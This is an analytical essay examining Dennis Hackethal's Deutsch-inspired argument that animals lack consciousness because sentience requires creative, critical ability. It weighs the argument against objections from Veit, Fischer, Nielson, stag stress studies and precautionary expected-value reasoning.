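# Dennis Hackethal on animal consciousness and which beings matter morally

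## Who Dennis Hackethal is and what the view takes from David Deutsch

Dennis Hackethal is a software engineer and writer who argues that animals are not conscious. He thinks consciousness comes from creativity, the ability to create new explanations. In his view, people have this ability and animals lack it, so animals do not suffer, and a machine would matter morally only if it had this ability.

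Most of Hackethal's premises come from David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch's books *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity* set out a general philosophy of knowledge. He has been blunt about the limits of animal thought but more cautious about what animals can feel, so his position only partly overlaps with Hackethal's.

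### Hackethal's work

In *A Window on Intelligence*, which he self-published in June 2020, Hackethal argued that researchers had made no progress toward simulating the human mind in software, and he proposed a research program for doing it. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for Deutsch and Hackethal means a program that is creative in the way people are. Hackethal also hosted *Artificial Creativity*, a podcast about how to build such a program. His interest in animals probably came from this work, since anyone who wants to program a mind has to decide which existing creatures have one. When the podcaster Christofer Lövgren discussed the new book with him in *A Window on Intelligence, with Dennis Hackethal*, the topics already included "why animals aren't intelligent or conscious."

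In Lövgren's later episode *Sentience, with Walter Veit, Dennis Hackethal, and Matt Guttman*, a debate, the philosopher Walter Veit argued that animals are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences, and Hackethal argued that they are not. Hackethal has also made this case in blog posts, including an FAQ on animal sentience and a post about "buggy dogs," and in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users treat animal suffering as a serious moral problem. *Liberty Through Reason*, a newer blog by Hackethal, covers rationality, freedom and education.

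Hackethal states his position most briefly in the forum comments, where he writes that animals lack a "critical ability" and that sentience stems from this ability alone. In his view, neither a stag nor a stag beetle has this ability, though the right programming could make both sentient.

### Persons and moral patients

Sentience covers any experience, including pain and pleasure. Some writers use the word as a synonym for consciousness and others, as the website Sentientism notes, use it for one component of consciousness. Treating the two words as synonyms is adequate for Hackethal's argument. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. An example is how a burn feels, as distinct from the nerve signals it sets off.

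A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake. The introduction to the Mindscape podcast episode *Jonathan Birch on Animal Sentience* illustrates this with the usual contrast between kicking a baby, which is immoral, and kicking a rock, which is not. Deutsch uses "person" to mean something different. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), he applied the word "people" to any beings, on Earth or elsewhere, that can create new explanations, so being a person doesn't depend on species or material.

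A being can belong to either category without belonging to the other. On most views a mouse is a moral patient because it can be hurt, but nobody thinks it is a person in Deutsch's sense. A program that devised new theories of physics without feeling anything would be a person by Deutsch's definition, though anyone who ties moral standing to feeling would say it was not a moral patient.

Hackethal's view rules out both cases: if sentience comes from creativity alone, the mouse feels nothing, and the program that invents physics must feel something. Hackethal does say that animals matter morally, but that their worth derives from their value to humans, for instance as pets or food. A house or a painting can have worth in the same way, so this does not make an animal a moral patient.

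### Guesses and criticism

Deutsch and Hackethal both work within critical rationalism, the philosopher Karl Popper's theory of knowledge. Popper held that people create knowledge by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses. A theory that has survived every criticism so far is the best one available, but it may still be false. Popper rejected the common view that people build knowledge up from observations, and that those observations justify their beliefs or make them more probable.

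In *David Deutsch* (2023), Deutsch gives the podcaster Naval the example of someone guessing that angels keep the stars from falling down. The guess fails under criticism because it doesn't explain why a few of the lights in the sky, the planets, wander while the rest keep a fixed pattern from night to night. A theory that does explain this is hard to find. Deutsch adds that it is also "hard to vary," because changing its details spoils what it explains, whereas angels could hold up anything in any pattern.

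Hackethal describes programming in the same way in *A Window on Intelligence*. A programmer jumps to a solution, tries variants, throws away the bad ones and keeps the best one left, if any. Hackethal calls this process creativity and says that it drives all human problem solving. The definition matters for the case about animals because it covers anything from finger paintings to theories of gravity if somebody made guesses and criticized them, but excludes novel output that came about in some other way.

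Hackethal also applies critical rationalism when deciding whether to hold the view. Many people who worry about animals reason with credences, or beliefs expressed as probabilities, and ask how sure one would have to be that a pig feels nothing before eating it. Hackethal declines to give a probability, and gives as the reason for holding the view that Hackethal knows of no unanswered criticism of it. By that standard, a single good objection would be enough to reject the view.

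### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. He gave the argument for this in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It begins with the claim that the brain's hardware is a general-purpose computer. Only speed and memory therefore limit which programs a brain can run, and people can add to both with the same technology that any faster thinker would use.

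The remaining possibility is that some concepts are permanently closed to humans, as quantum mechanics is closed to apes. Deutsch attributes this opinion to the astronomer Martin Rees. He replies that any special brain part needed for such a concept would still work by receiving and sending signals and adjusting the levels of chemicals. An artificial device could compute the same signals and adjustments, and a person fitted with it would then have the missing capacity. Deutsch concedes that no experiment could refute the general claim that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory. The case for it is that nobody who asserts a permanent limit has a good explanation of why the limit exists.

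Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults, on one literacy survey, cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked whether they could invent quantum computing. Deutsch answered that serious brain damage can make such things impossible, but that below-average performance on this scale must come from software, meaning people's acquired ideas and interests. He said that a friend of his will never speak Mandarin because the friend will never want to enough, though nothing in the friend's brain prevents it. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, calls this hard to reconcile with studies in which identical twins raised apart turn out very alike. Deutsch thinks that such studies leave too much uncontrolled. This dispute is about how humans differ from one another, however, so Deutsch could be wrong about much of it without having to change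 his view of wolves.

Deutsch also holds that the ability is all or nothing. If a being can reach any idea, others can surpass it only in speed or memory, so there are no degrees of being a universal explainer. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that children are universal. On AGI, he told Naval that once a program can do the basic thing, it can do everything.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) wrote that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people," which makes personhood sound like a matter of degree, but added that their brains were not inadequate. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch guesses that early humans had genuine creativity and spent nearly all of it on copying the habits of their elders. On that account, a being can have the full ability while producing very little that is new.

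The argument does not rule out a creature with a small, fixed amount of creativity. A range is either complete or incomplete, but incomplete ranges can vary in size, so a being might be able to create explanations about doors and branches and nothing else. Patel raised this possibility, and Deutsch responded by explaining animal behavior in another way.

### Knowledge in genes and knowledge in minds

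For Deutsch, knowledge is information with causal power, and it can exist without a knower. The design of a wing, for example, is knowledge held in a bird's genes. Naval told Deutsch that only two systems are known to create knowledge, biological evolution and human beings, and asked how they differ. Deutsch replied that evolution has no foresight. It varies genes blindly and keeps what survives, so it can reach a design only through small steps that each produce a viable organism.

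The bombardier beetle's ability to squirt boiling liquid at its enemies could evolve gradually, because even cold liquid would have been of some use and each increase in temperature would have helped slightly more. No species has evolved the ability to light a campfire, though many would have benefited, and Deutsch explains this by saying that half a campfire is no use. People can cross such gaps by thinking through a series of ideas that would not work until they reach one that does. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that the clothes and campfires of early humans depended on knowledge that was not in their genes and that they had created by thinking.

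Evolution creates new things rather than just reshuffling old parts. Deutsch told Naval, for example, that the pterodactyl's ability to fly existed nowhere in its ancestors. But according to Nautilus, Deutsch holds that evolution can only produce knowledge of things that affected whether some gene spread, and that this knowledge is not explanatory.

If these are the only two sources, and animals do not have the human one, then whatever an animal knows must have come from its genes. Hackethal's case depends most on this step, and the obvious difficulty is that animals cope with things their ancestors never met. Patel gave the example of a cat that wants to get through a closed door. Though it has seen no other cat do this, it climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the handle, apparently making a guess and then testing it.

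Deutsch called the behavior "perfectly compatible" with a complete lack of creativity. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that particular pattern of trees, so its genes cannot contain a list of left and right turns. They contain a program that generates suitable behavior from what the wolf senses. Robotics has nothing close to this program, yet it would lead another wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. The cat may be working a door handle with the program it would use on a branch. Telling a frightening story about a wolf, as humans do around a campfire, takes far less programming, but no animal can do it. Deutsch considers storytelling the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

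Deutsch also gave an example of failure, in which a dog is stuck in a bush. The dog shakes itself until it gets free, and has no concept of making matters worse for a moment to get out. But Deutsch allows that a species could easily have a program for doing that too, if its ancestors had often needed it.

The account looks weakest here by Deutsch's own standard, that a good explanation is hard to vary. It attributes the cat's success to a rich genetic program and the dog's failure to a gap in the program, so it can accommodate either result. It does rule out some behavior. An animal that told a story, or that made fire without a long line of ancestors with partly useful versions of the skill, would be strong evidence against it. But Deutsch's examples leave open how to explain much of the behavior between using a door handle and making a fire.

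Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, though he calls such a project highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. The decisive difference between apes and people is therefore their software. Deutsch says nobody yet has a theory of how the human software works, so the claim that apes lack it rests on their behavior and can't be checked by looking inside their brains.

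### What Deutsch says about animal minds

In a passage on AGI that a blog reproduced in November, Deutsch (2014) says that apes show no hint of general intelligence even when they pass the mirror test, in which researchers look for signs that an animal recognizes its own reflection. He then cites the primatologist Richard Byrne's work on gorillas, which he reads as showing that apes pick up useful behaviors from one another without ever understanding what the behaviors are for. Deutsch concludes that the explanation of ape cognition "really is behaviouristic," meaning that one can account for it without supposing that the ape has ideas about what it is doing.

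There is less evidence of Deutsch's view on whether animals suffer. The subject came up when Patel asked why it would be wrong to create an AGI by simulating human evolution, which Deutsch has said would be the greatest crime in history. Patel took Deutsch's theory to be that only a general intelligence can suffer, and Deutsch didn't correct him. Deutsch answered that our ancestors were already suffering when they used their creativity only to copy, because the creativity was genuine. He thus tied suffering to creativity, much as Hackethal does, but he claimed only that creative beings suffer. A person could accept that and still think that a dog with a broken leg suffers too.

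Deutsch's most considered statement is also the most cautious. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, while discussing studies on hunted stags, Deutsch writes that science can say little about which animals have qualia until someone explains what qualia are. Fallible Pieces takes the main point to be that we do not currently know whether animals suffer, and asks whether prudence would be wise in the meantime. Deutsch expects this ignorance to end. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, the science writer John Horgan asked whether consciousness would always remain a mystery. Deutsch answered that nothing worth understanding stays mysterious forever, and listed qualia, creativity and free will together under consciousness, which does not amount to saying that one produces the other.

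Hackethal quotes the stag passage with approval and goes further. In the forum comments, he gives as "my current view" the claim that sentience stems from the critical ability alone. In the next sentence, he uses the words "following Deutsch" to introduce the claim that this ability is binary.

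## The argument that consciousness comes from creativity

Hackethal's argument has four premises. The first is quoted from *A Window on Intelligence*, and the others from the forum comments.

1. People can create ideas and criticize them. A programmer, Hackethal writes, "guesses solutions, criticizes them, and picks the best remaining one," and this process "fuels all human problem solving."
2. A being has this ability fully or not at all. It is "a binary matter, not a matter of degrees."
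3. Sentience "stems from this ability alone."
4. Animals lack the ability. Of stags and stag beetles, Hackethal writes, "I don't think either one has any of it."

It follows that animals are not sentient. Hackethal has little other defense of his position if a premise fails, because he also writes that if animals are sentient, harming them is immoral, "Full stop." Another user asked whether he would help any number of animals instead of one human. He answered that he would not, unless he found a reason to drop his view.

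### What "critical ability" means

"A critical ability" most likely means an ability to look for faults in ideas, rather than a crucial ability. Hackethal uses "critical" in that sense earlier in the same comment, when he says that animals behave like humans only when the humans "are not being critical but enacting automated routines."

The phrase seems to restate the earlier talk of creativity, though Hackethal does not equate the two terms in the comments. In his book, creativity consists of guessing and criticizing. The all-or-nothing ability, an idea he credits to Deutsch, is the ability to create explanations, which involves both.

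The change of emphasis still matters because many things produce variations, including genes when they mutate and animals when they try one movement after another. If people have a unique ability, it is more likely to be the ability to reject an idea for a reason.

### Why the conclusion depends on premise 3

Only premise 3 connects what an animal can think with what it can feel, so someone could accept every other premise and still believe that dogs feel pain. Deutsch comes close to this position, since he denies that animals are creative but leaves open which of them have qualia.

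Premise 2 isn't strictly necessary for the conclusion. If animals have no creativity, it doesn't matter whether some other creature could have a little. But premise 2 makes premise 4 much easier to defend. If creativity came in degrees, Hackethal would have to show that animals have none, and examples showing that they have much less than people wouldn't be enough.

In the forum comments, Hackethal presents premise 3 as his current view and does not derive it from anything else. His general reason for holding his views on animals is that he knows of no criticism he has left unanswered. He can use this to decide when to keep an idea, but it doesn't explain why criticizing ideas should produce feelings.

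His book contains some material for an explanation. Hackethal argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process and that the simulation is not a fake, because "the information processing is the same." He also says all thinking is computation. If experience is computation too, whether a creature feels anything depends on the program its brain runs. This fits his remark that the right programming could make a stag sentient. But it shows at most that some program produces experience. A program that monitors the body for damage seems as good a candidate as one that criticizes ideas.

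A defender could also start from the book's definition of a problem as a conflict between ideas. One of Hackethal's examples is Charles Babbage, whose desire to save sailors conflicted with the reality that they were dying because of errors in navigation tables. Suffering arguably involves such a conflict, since the sufferer wants things to be different, and a creature without ideas couldn't have that conflict. Hackethal does not apply the definition to pain in that chapter. The argument would work better for grief than for a burn, which seems to hurt before the person has formed an idea about it.

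Hackethal has also proposed a "Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind." According to *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind* (2021), which rejects it, the theory is that ideas within a mind copy themselves and compete, and that this competition explains creativity the way competition between genes explains adaptation. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't explain why a mind full of competing ideas feels anything.

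Premise 3 also claims both that the ability is necessary for sentience, so nothing without it can feel, and that it is sufficient, so anything with it does feel. The conclusion about animals requires only necessity, while sufficiency matters mainly for machines. Deutsch's remark about the suffering of early humans supports sufficiency at most.

Humans whose creativity is idle, undeveloped or damaged are a better test of whether feelings require creativity than healthy adults are. Healthy adults have both, but they also have a mammal's nerves and hormones, and any of these might be responsible for the feelings.

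### Sleepwalkers and other hard cases

Hackethal uses sleepwalkers as an example of humans acting without criticism, and he calls humans in that state "pretty comparable to animals." Sleepwalkers can open doors and go down stairs, and they usually remember little of it. The example is a fair warning against inferring experience from complicated behavior. But people can forget experiences they did have, and sleepwalkers are also asleep, whereas a dog chasing a ball is awake.

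An awake person on autopilot is a closer match. Someone who drives home by habit may remember nothing about the road, but if they had a toothache, they probably felt it the whole way.

The sleepwalker example also leaves unclear whether sentience requires having the ability or using it. Hackethal's wording mostly suggests having it, since he writes that an organism "either has it or it doesn't." But a sleepwalker still has the ability and isn't using it. If having it were enough for experience, the sleepwalker would be having experiences and so be a poor model for an animal that has none. Perhaps having the ability makes someone a sentient being, and using it produces their experience at a given moment.

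The view that experience requires active criticism fails for a person in great pain. Someone with a kidney stone may be unable to think about anything else, let alone look for errors in ideas, so on this view pain would fade as it became overwhelming. If merely having the ability to criticize is enough, then an ability the person isn't using must explain why they feel agony and a dog supposedly does not, and it is hard to see how it could.

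I think Hackethal's best answer would be that the creative program runs whenever a person is awake, mostly unnoticed, and that pain does not stop it. This would account for the toothache and the kidney stone, and sleepwalking could be a state in which the program is off. But the only evidence that the program is running in the person with the kidney stone may be that the person feels pain, which the program was meant to explain.

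A newborn has explained nothing, and much of what it does, such as crying and sucking, is inborn. If we judged newborns by their behavior alone, as Deutsch judges apes, they would not seem creative. Critical rationalists have a reason to treat them differently. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that a mind can absorb knowledge passively and argues that all learning takes guessing and criticism. On that account, nobody could teach a baby to be creative, because it would already have to be creative to learn the lesson. This leaves open when creativity begins. If it began some weeks after birth, Hackethal would have to say that the baby felt nothing before then.

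Severe dementia raises the problem in reverse. A patient may lose the ability to form explanations and still wince when a nurse moves a broken hip. The disease progresses gradually, but if the ability is all or nothing, it must disappear at a particular moment, and on Hackethal's view all feeling would disappear with it. He could say that the ability survives as long as the patient can make even a confused guess about which door leads to the bathroom. But if such a small sign is enough, it is harder to deny that Patel's door-opening cat has the ability too.

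In July 2022, on *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast that often discusses Popper and Deutsch, Bruce Nielson argued that some people are not universal explainers but can still reason to a degree. He cited insanity, dreams and extreme mental disability. If he is right, premise 2 is false even among humans.

Dreams are also a problem for premise 3. A dreamer may be terrified while accepting absurdities they would reject on waking, so experience seems to continue when criticism has mostly stopped. Hackethal could reply that dreamers are still inventing things, but then sentience would come from guessing, and "critical ability" would be a misleading name for its source.

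Hackethal says he has answered the common objections in his blog posts. He does not discuss newborns, dementia, dreams or overwhelming pain in his forum comments.

### Whether a creature could be slightly creative

Deutsch's argument for universality left open the possibility that a creature could be slightly creative, which the LessWrong post tries to rule out. The post argues that there is no such thing as a partially universal knowledge creator, and that dogs therefore have "no ability whatsoever" to create knowledge. Instead, it argues, dogs have programs supplied by evolution, with settings that experience can adjust.

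Hackethal's reason is that programming a universal device is easier than building a limited one, which is why washing machines contain general-purpose chips. He argues that guessing and criticizing work on any problem, so restricting them to a few would take extra machinery.

The history of computing in Hackethal's own book suggests that a limited form of creativity could have come before universal creativity, as limited calculators came before universal computers. Babbage worked on the difference engine, a machine for calculating tables, before he conceived of the analytical engine, which would have been universal. The difference engine could not have run every program, but it would still have computed something. General-purpose chips are cheap now because engineers already know how to make them, whereas evolution began without that knowledge.

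The post is more persuasive when it argues that a small change can turn a limited system into a universal one, so the gap between apes and people could be enormous even if their brains differ only slightly. That would explain why no animal does science, but it would not show that animals create nothing.

### Animal learning and memes

Nielson's main objection is to premise 4. Deutsch accepts that animals have some memes, which are ideas or behaviors that spread by copying. In a February 2024 episode of The Theory of Anything, Nielson asked how this could be consistent with Deutsch's claim that all animal knowledge is in the genes, since memes are by definition knowledge outside the genes. When a young ape copies a way of preparing food, its genes may give it the ability to copy, but they don't contain the technique.

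Deutsch's reading of Richard Byrne's gorilla research explains how a technique could spread without creativity, since apes can copy it without understanding it. It doesn't explain how the first animal came up with the technique. The obvious explanation is trial and error. Drawing on Byrne, Nielson says that nearly all animals learn this way. Byrne regards such learning as a form of evolution that eliminates an animal's failed behaviors rather than the animal itself.

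This is close to Hackethal's account of creativity. Hackethal writes of the programmer's method, "This process is evolution: trial and error correction." If that were the whole definition, a rat learning a maze would be creative.

Hackethal therefore has to distinguish criticism from failure. The rat gives up a turn because it led nowhere, whereas a person can reject a plan before anyone tries it, because it contradicts something else they believe. I think this difference is real and a good reason to include "critical" in the ability's name.

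Byrne, however, argues that great apes have something in between, a kind of "insight" that uses mental models and from which human insight grew. Nielson explains that Byrne and Deutsch look at different levels of the same behavior. Deutsch concentrates on single gestures that the ape does not seem to understand, while Byrne looks at how the ape puts together a whole program of action to reach a new goal. If Byrne is right, apes may have a limited version of what people have, which would be a problem for premises 2 and 4.

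In March 2024, Nielson explored a way to keep Deutsch's theory by putting animal learning, animal memes and the immune system into a separate category, "simul-knowledge." He found the category remarkably easy to define, using only the definition of knowledge that Deutsch developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto and leaving out the further criteria that Deutsch leaves implicit. So animal learning fails to count as knowledge only because of those implicit criteria.

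Hackethal could concede that animals learn things that are not in their genes and still deny that they criticize ideas. But he would lose an argument for premise 4, because he could no longer infer that animals lack creativity from the claim that their genes contain everything they know.

### Consciousness by degrees

Many people think that sentience, like most complex traits, evolved gradually. Hackethal can accept that some experiences are fainter than others, but if premises 2 and 3 are true, having part of the ability can't make a creature partly sentient.

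Pain could plausibly have evolved in small steps. Even a crude unpleasant feeling might have helped an animal avoid injury, and finer feelings might have helped more. Nielson holds that feelings are different from ideas and evolved earlier, and that genes use pleasure and pain to coerce or encourage us. If feelings are older than creativity, premise 3 is false.

A defender of Hackethal could use this account to argue that only a being that might decide to do otherwise needs a reason to care. A creature that runs a fixed program needs no coercion, because its genes can make it pull its paw away. I think this is a better argument for premise 3 than anything in the forum comments, because it gives feelings a purpose and offers a reason they would arrive with creativity. But animals that learn by trial and error don't run entirely fixed programs either, and pain could help steer what they learn.

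Another user on the forum replied to Hackethal by bringing up Neanderthals, who were not *Homo sapiens* but very plausibly could suffer. The user knew of no plausible evolutionary story in which sentience appeared only after Neanderthals. Hackethal answered that he was no expert on them and turned to present-day animals. He could count Neanderthals as people, but that would only move the sudden appearance of sentience to an earlier point in evolution.

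Wherever the jump happened, a child who could suffer had parents who could not, although all three had nearly the same genes and made the same sounds when injured. If Deutsch is right that early people used almost all their creativity to copy their elders, the child may also have behaved much like its parents all its life. This is possible, but an observer could not have told from their behavior which of them felt pain, and behavior is Hackethal's main evidence that animals feel none.

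## Whether evidence about animals can settle the matter

People usually judge whether an animal suffers by how it behaves and what happens in its body. Hackethal relies on behavior too, and says in the forum comments that he has documented "extensive evidence of animals behaving as though they are not sentient but robotic." Yet he also says that animal sentience "just isn't a scientific question," and that he would not accept an experiment merely because it came out in his favor. Whether he can hold both positions depends on what he infers from the robotic behavior.

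### Animals as robots

An animal looks robotic when it continues a routine that has stopped making sense. The textbook example is the greylag goose, which retrieves a stray egg by hooking its bill over it and rolling it back to the nest. If someone takes the egg away partway through, the goose often finishes the movement with nothing under its bill. Deutsch's dog, shaking itself in a bush, is similar. The title of Hackethal's post on "buggy dogs" suggests the same idea, since a program with a bug will keep doing something pointless.

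The goose's behavior is good evidence that it doesn't understand what the movement is for, but much weaker evidence that it feels nothing. People keep scratching a mosquito bite although they know that scratching makes it worse, and they still feel the itch.

Hackethal would do better to treat such behavior as evidence only about creativity. A creative animal would sometimes solve problems that no inherited routine covers, so observing animals can support or undermine the premise that they lack creativity. Observation can't show that sentience stems from creativity, because that is a philosophical claim. If he limited the evidence this way, he could consistently cite animal behavior while dismissing experiments on animal suffering. But his comments present the behavior as a sign that animals are not sentient.

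Hackethal has a better case against reading human feelings into animals. University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* gives the "guilty look" as a classic example. An owner comes home to a mess, the dog lowers its ears and tucks its tail, and the owner sees remorse. The dog may only be reacting to the owner's anger. But if it is afraid of the owner, it still feels something, so the owner's mistake about remorse doesn't show that the dog is an unfeeling robot.

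### The debate with Walter Veit

The podcast debate Lövgren hosted covered "animals as mere robots" and whether consciousness arrived in one jump or evolved gradually. It probably took place around 2021, the date of the latest papers Veit supplied for it. The third guest, software engineer Matt Guttman, argued that it really is hard to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all, which is known as the hard problem of consciousness.

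Veit thinks consciousness can be very basic. According to Sentientism's notes on a later interview, he thinks it doesn't require a rich memory and suggests that an elephant might feel more pleasure and pain than a human. The notes also include his point that the capacity "costs something." If so, evolution would probably have removed it from animals that didn't benefit from it.

In a reply to critics of his book on animal consciousness, Veit quotes a reviewer's summary of it, according to which consciousness arose during the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution that began about 540 million years ago. In Veit's theory, its function is to help animals deal with what he calls pathological complexity, roughly the difficulty of the trade-offs involved in staying alive and reproducing. A hungry crab may have to choose between reaching food and avoiding a predator. Pleasure and pain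 could let it compare the two on a single scale.

This gives feelings a purpose, which Hackethal's comments do not. It also explains why pain is unpleasant, which doesn't follow from an ability to criticize ideas. But Guttman's point is a problem for both men, because a crab could apparently weigh hunger against danger using signals it doesn't feel, and a mind could apparently criticize ideas without feeling anything.

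### What the stag studies measured

Hackethal's main reason for setting the science aside comes from Deutsch. He quotes a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* in which Deutsch discusses two British studies of hunted stags. In 1997, the National Trust, a conservation charity, commissioned the zoologists Patrick Bateson and Elizabeth Bradshaw to determine whether the stags suffer. They measured enzyme levels in the blood, among other things, and reported that the stags do suffer, because the hunt is "grossly stressful" and "agonizing."

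The following year, the Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for hunting, commissioned another study, led by the veterinary physiologist Roger Harris. He concluded that the levels resembled those of a human enjoying a sport such as football. Bateson responded that nothing in Harris's report contradicted his own.

Deutsch agrees with Bateson about that, but only because he thinks neither study was relevant to the question. Both teams measured bodily quantities. Inferring suffering from these requires assuming that the quantities called "stress" and "agony" come with the feelings of the same names, which is what the public wanted the researchers to find out. Deutsch therefore thinks science can't answer the question until it has a theory of qualia.

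Someone on the forum also mentioned that anti-anxiety drugs moderate anxiety-like states in animals, and Hackethal gave the same answer. The drugs are somewhat better evidence than the enzymes. If a drug that calms people also calms an animal, the two probably share a mechanism. But Hackethal can say that the mechanism produces a feeling only in people.

Harris's comparison with football shows that these enzymes are a poor measure of suffering even in humans, since they don't distinguish agony from hard exercise. Researchers could look for a measure that does in people, then look for it in stags. *Animal sentience*, a review of the disputes over fish and invertebrates, recommends a similar approach to perception, especially vision. Human brains process some sights without the person being aware of them. If scientists can work out what differs when people see something consciously, they can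 look for the same difference in animals.

Deutsch could object that this still assumes that a link found in humans holds in stags. It does, and that makes the conclusion fallible, but critical rationalists think all conclusions are fallible. Hackethal can't observe other people's feelings either. He infers them from a theory that connects feeling with creativity, a connection nobody has detected in an experiment.

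The passage also doesn't support the claim that stags feel nothing. If science can't yet detect suffering, it can't rule it out either, so Hackethal's denial has to rest entirely on his philosophical argument.

### The exchange with Bob Fischer

On the forum, Hackethal discussed the stag studies with Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University and a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, which studies how to do the most good.

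Fischer conceded that nobody can detect qualia directly, but argued that Hackethal was asking too much of the evidence. He brought up Neanderthals, whom people judge to have been sentient based on their behavior, nervous systems and place in evolution. The case is weaker for more distant relatives, and Fischer accepted that people disagree about how quickly it weakens. He still thought the evidence for stags, and even for stag beetles, differed from the evidence for Neanderthals only in degree.

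On behavior, Hackethal replied that present-day animals act "utterly differently from humans," except when humans are on autopilot, as in sleepwalking. He referred Fischer to his blog posts for the points about nervous systems and evolutionary relatedness.

Fischer then argued that it would have been less reasonable to believe that the stags suffered if Bateson and Bradshaw had not found the signs of stress. Finding those signs can therefore make the belief more reasonable.

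For anyone who uses credences, this follows from arithmetic. Suppose someone is 50% confident that hunted stags suffer, expects with 80% confidence that the researchers will find signs of stress, and would drop to 30% if they didn't. The initial 50% has to equal the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each result is:

0.50 = (0.80 × credence after finding stress) + (0.20 × 0.30)

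The credence after finding stress is therefore 55%. The rise is small because the person already expected the result.

Hackethal replied that the outcome "wouldn't matter either way." He said he would not suddenly accept the experiment if it supported his view, and that the researchers would still be assuming their conclusion. He later added, "We have different epistemologies." A commenter on the LessWrong post *The worldview of David Deutsch* describes the difference by saying that, for Deutsch, evidence can help people eliminate theories but can't make a sweeping theory more probable.

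Fischer's argument still works in a modified form. If hunted stags suffer, we would expect them to show signs of distress, so finding none would have been a criticism of the claim that they suffer. Hunted stags do show such signs, so the claim passed this test. Popper thought that passing such a test was a reason to prefer a theory over others, but not a reason to call it probable.

Hackethal could have given a better reply. A stag that felt nothing would still need adrenaline and working muscles to outrun a pack of dogs, so his theory also predicts the enzymes, and a result that both theories predict can't decide between them. This is a fairly good answer to the enzyme evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring every possible experiment. If a future study found a bodily sign that always accompanied felt pain in humans and never occurred without it, finding that sign in stags would be hard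 for him to explain.

### What scientists think

Many scientists are willing to draw conclusions without a finished theory of qualia. In April 2024, a group of researchers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. MetaFilter's *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* (2024) counted 88 signatories and reproduced the three points:

- There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds.
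- There is at least "a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects.
- Where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The first two points are about evidence, while the third is about ethics, so someone could accept the science and still dispute what we owe to insects.

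In *Why is animal consciousness controversial*, Birch (2024) says the idea that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences is far less controversial in science than it used to be. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts it was ever very controversial outside science, because people don't seriously doubt that their pets are sentient. In September 2025, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take the possibility of insect sentience seriously.

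A critical rationalist rightly asks whether the evidence refutes any rival theory, rather than accepting a theory because 88 researchers signed it. Those researchers draw on many kinds of evidence. Birch and colleagues write that awareness can be studied through behavior, physiology or brain function, and that no single test is essential. For example, an animal that uses information from a mirror provides some evidence of awareness, but one that fails the mirror test may still be aware. Having many kinds of evidence is useful because an objection to one kind may not apply to another. If a chemical also rises during exercise, that may weaken it as evidence, but it doesn't explain away an animal's choices.

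Marian Dawkins, a biologist who studies animal behavior and welfare, cautions that complex behavior can occur without sentience. Humans do some complicated things without awareness, so cleverness alone doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. This supports Hackethal against anyone who treats clever behavior as proof of sentience. But it also applies to his own theory, because he needs a reason to think that creative behavior, unlike other complex behavior, can't occur without sentience.

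### One human or many animals

Fischer was more interested in what follows if Hackethal is wrong than in whether he might be right. Hackethal had called it good news that animal suffering might be a "non issue." Fischer answered that this was "an awfully big bet," and that Hackethal would have to be extremely confident to justify it.

A forum user then gave a numerical example. Suppose you can either improve one human's welfare or do something that would help each of a number of animals just as much, provided they are sentient. If you have a 1% credence that they are, helping 100 animals has the same expected value as helping the human (100 × 0.01 = 1), and helping 101 has more. With a credence of one in a million, helping the animals would be better only if there were more than a million of them.

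This calculation assumes that each animal could benefit as much as the human, and that many small chances of helping are worth as much as one certainty. If each animal could benefit only a tenth as much, the threshold at a 1% chance would be 1,000 animals.

Farms hold far more shrimps than that. Rethink Priorities has estimated that they held about 230 billion at any one time in 2020. At 1%, giving each of them a benefit would be worth as much as giving the same benefit to 2.3 billion people. Some readers will take this as a reason to help shrimps, and others as a reason to distrust the method.

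Hackethal still chose the human, however many animals there were. The user also asked whether Hackethal might one day find a reason to drop his view, and he said yes. He called the questions "rather math-y" and said he was going along with them only to play devil's advocate against his own views.

These answers are consistent, but they treat choosing a theory and choosing a policy as the same thing. A critical rationalist can tentatively hold that a gun is unloaded and still refuse to point it at someone, because a mistake would kill a person. That is a good criticism of pointing the gun even if nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. Similarly, "If this theory is wrong, we are torturing billions of animals" is a criticism of how farms treat animals, and it doesn't require assigning a probability to the theory being wrong. Hackethal could correctly reply that we can't guard against every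 possible mistake, but he would still have to explain why this one, which he admits he might be making, isn't worth guarding against.

Precaution doesn't always require the multiplication either. *Animal sentience* recommends precaution in policymaking while the science stays uncertain. That could mean stunning a lobster before boiling it, which costs a restaurant little and doesn't commit anyone to letting a person die for the sake of 101 lobsters. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Birch was enthusiastic about policymakers using citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public consider a question together, to handle this uncertainty.

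### Pascal's Wager

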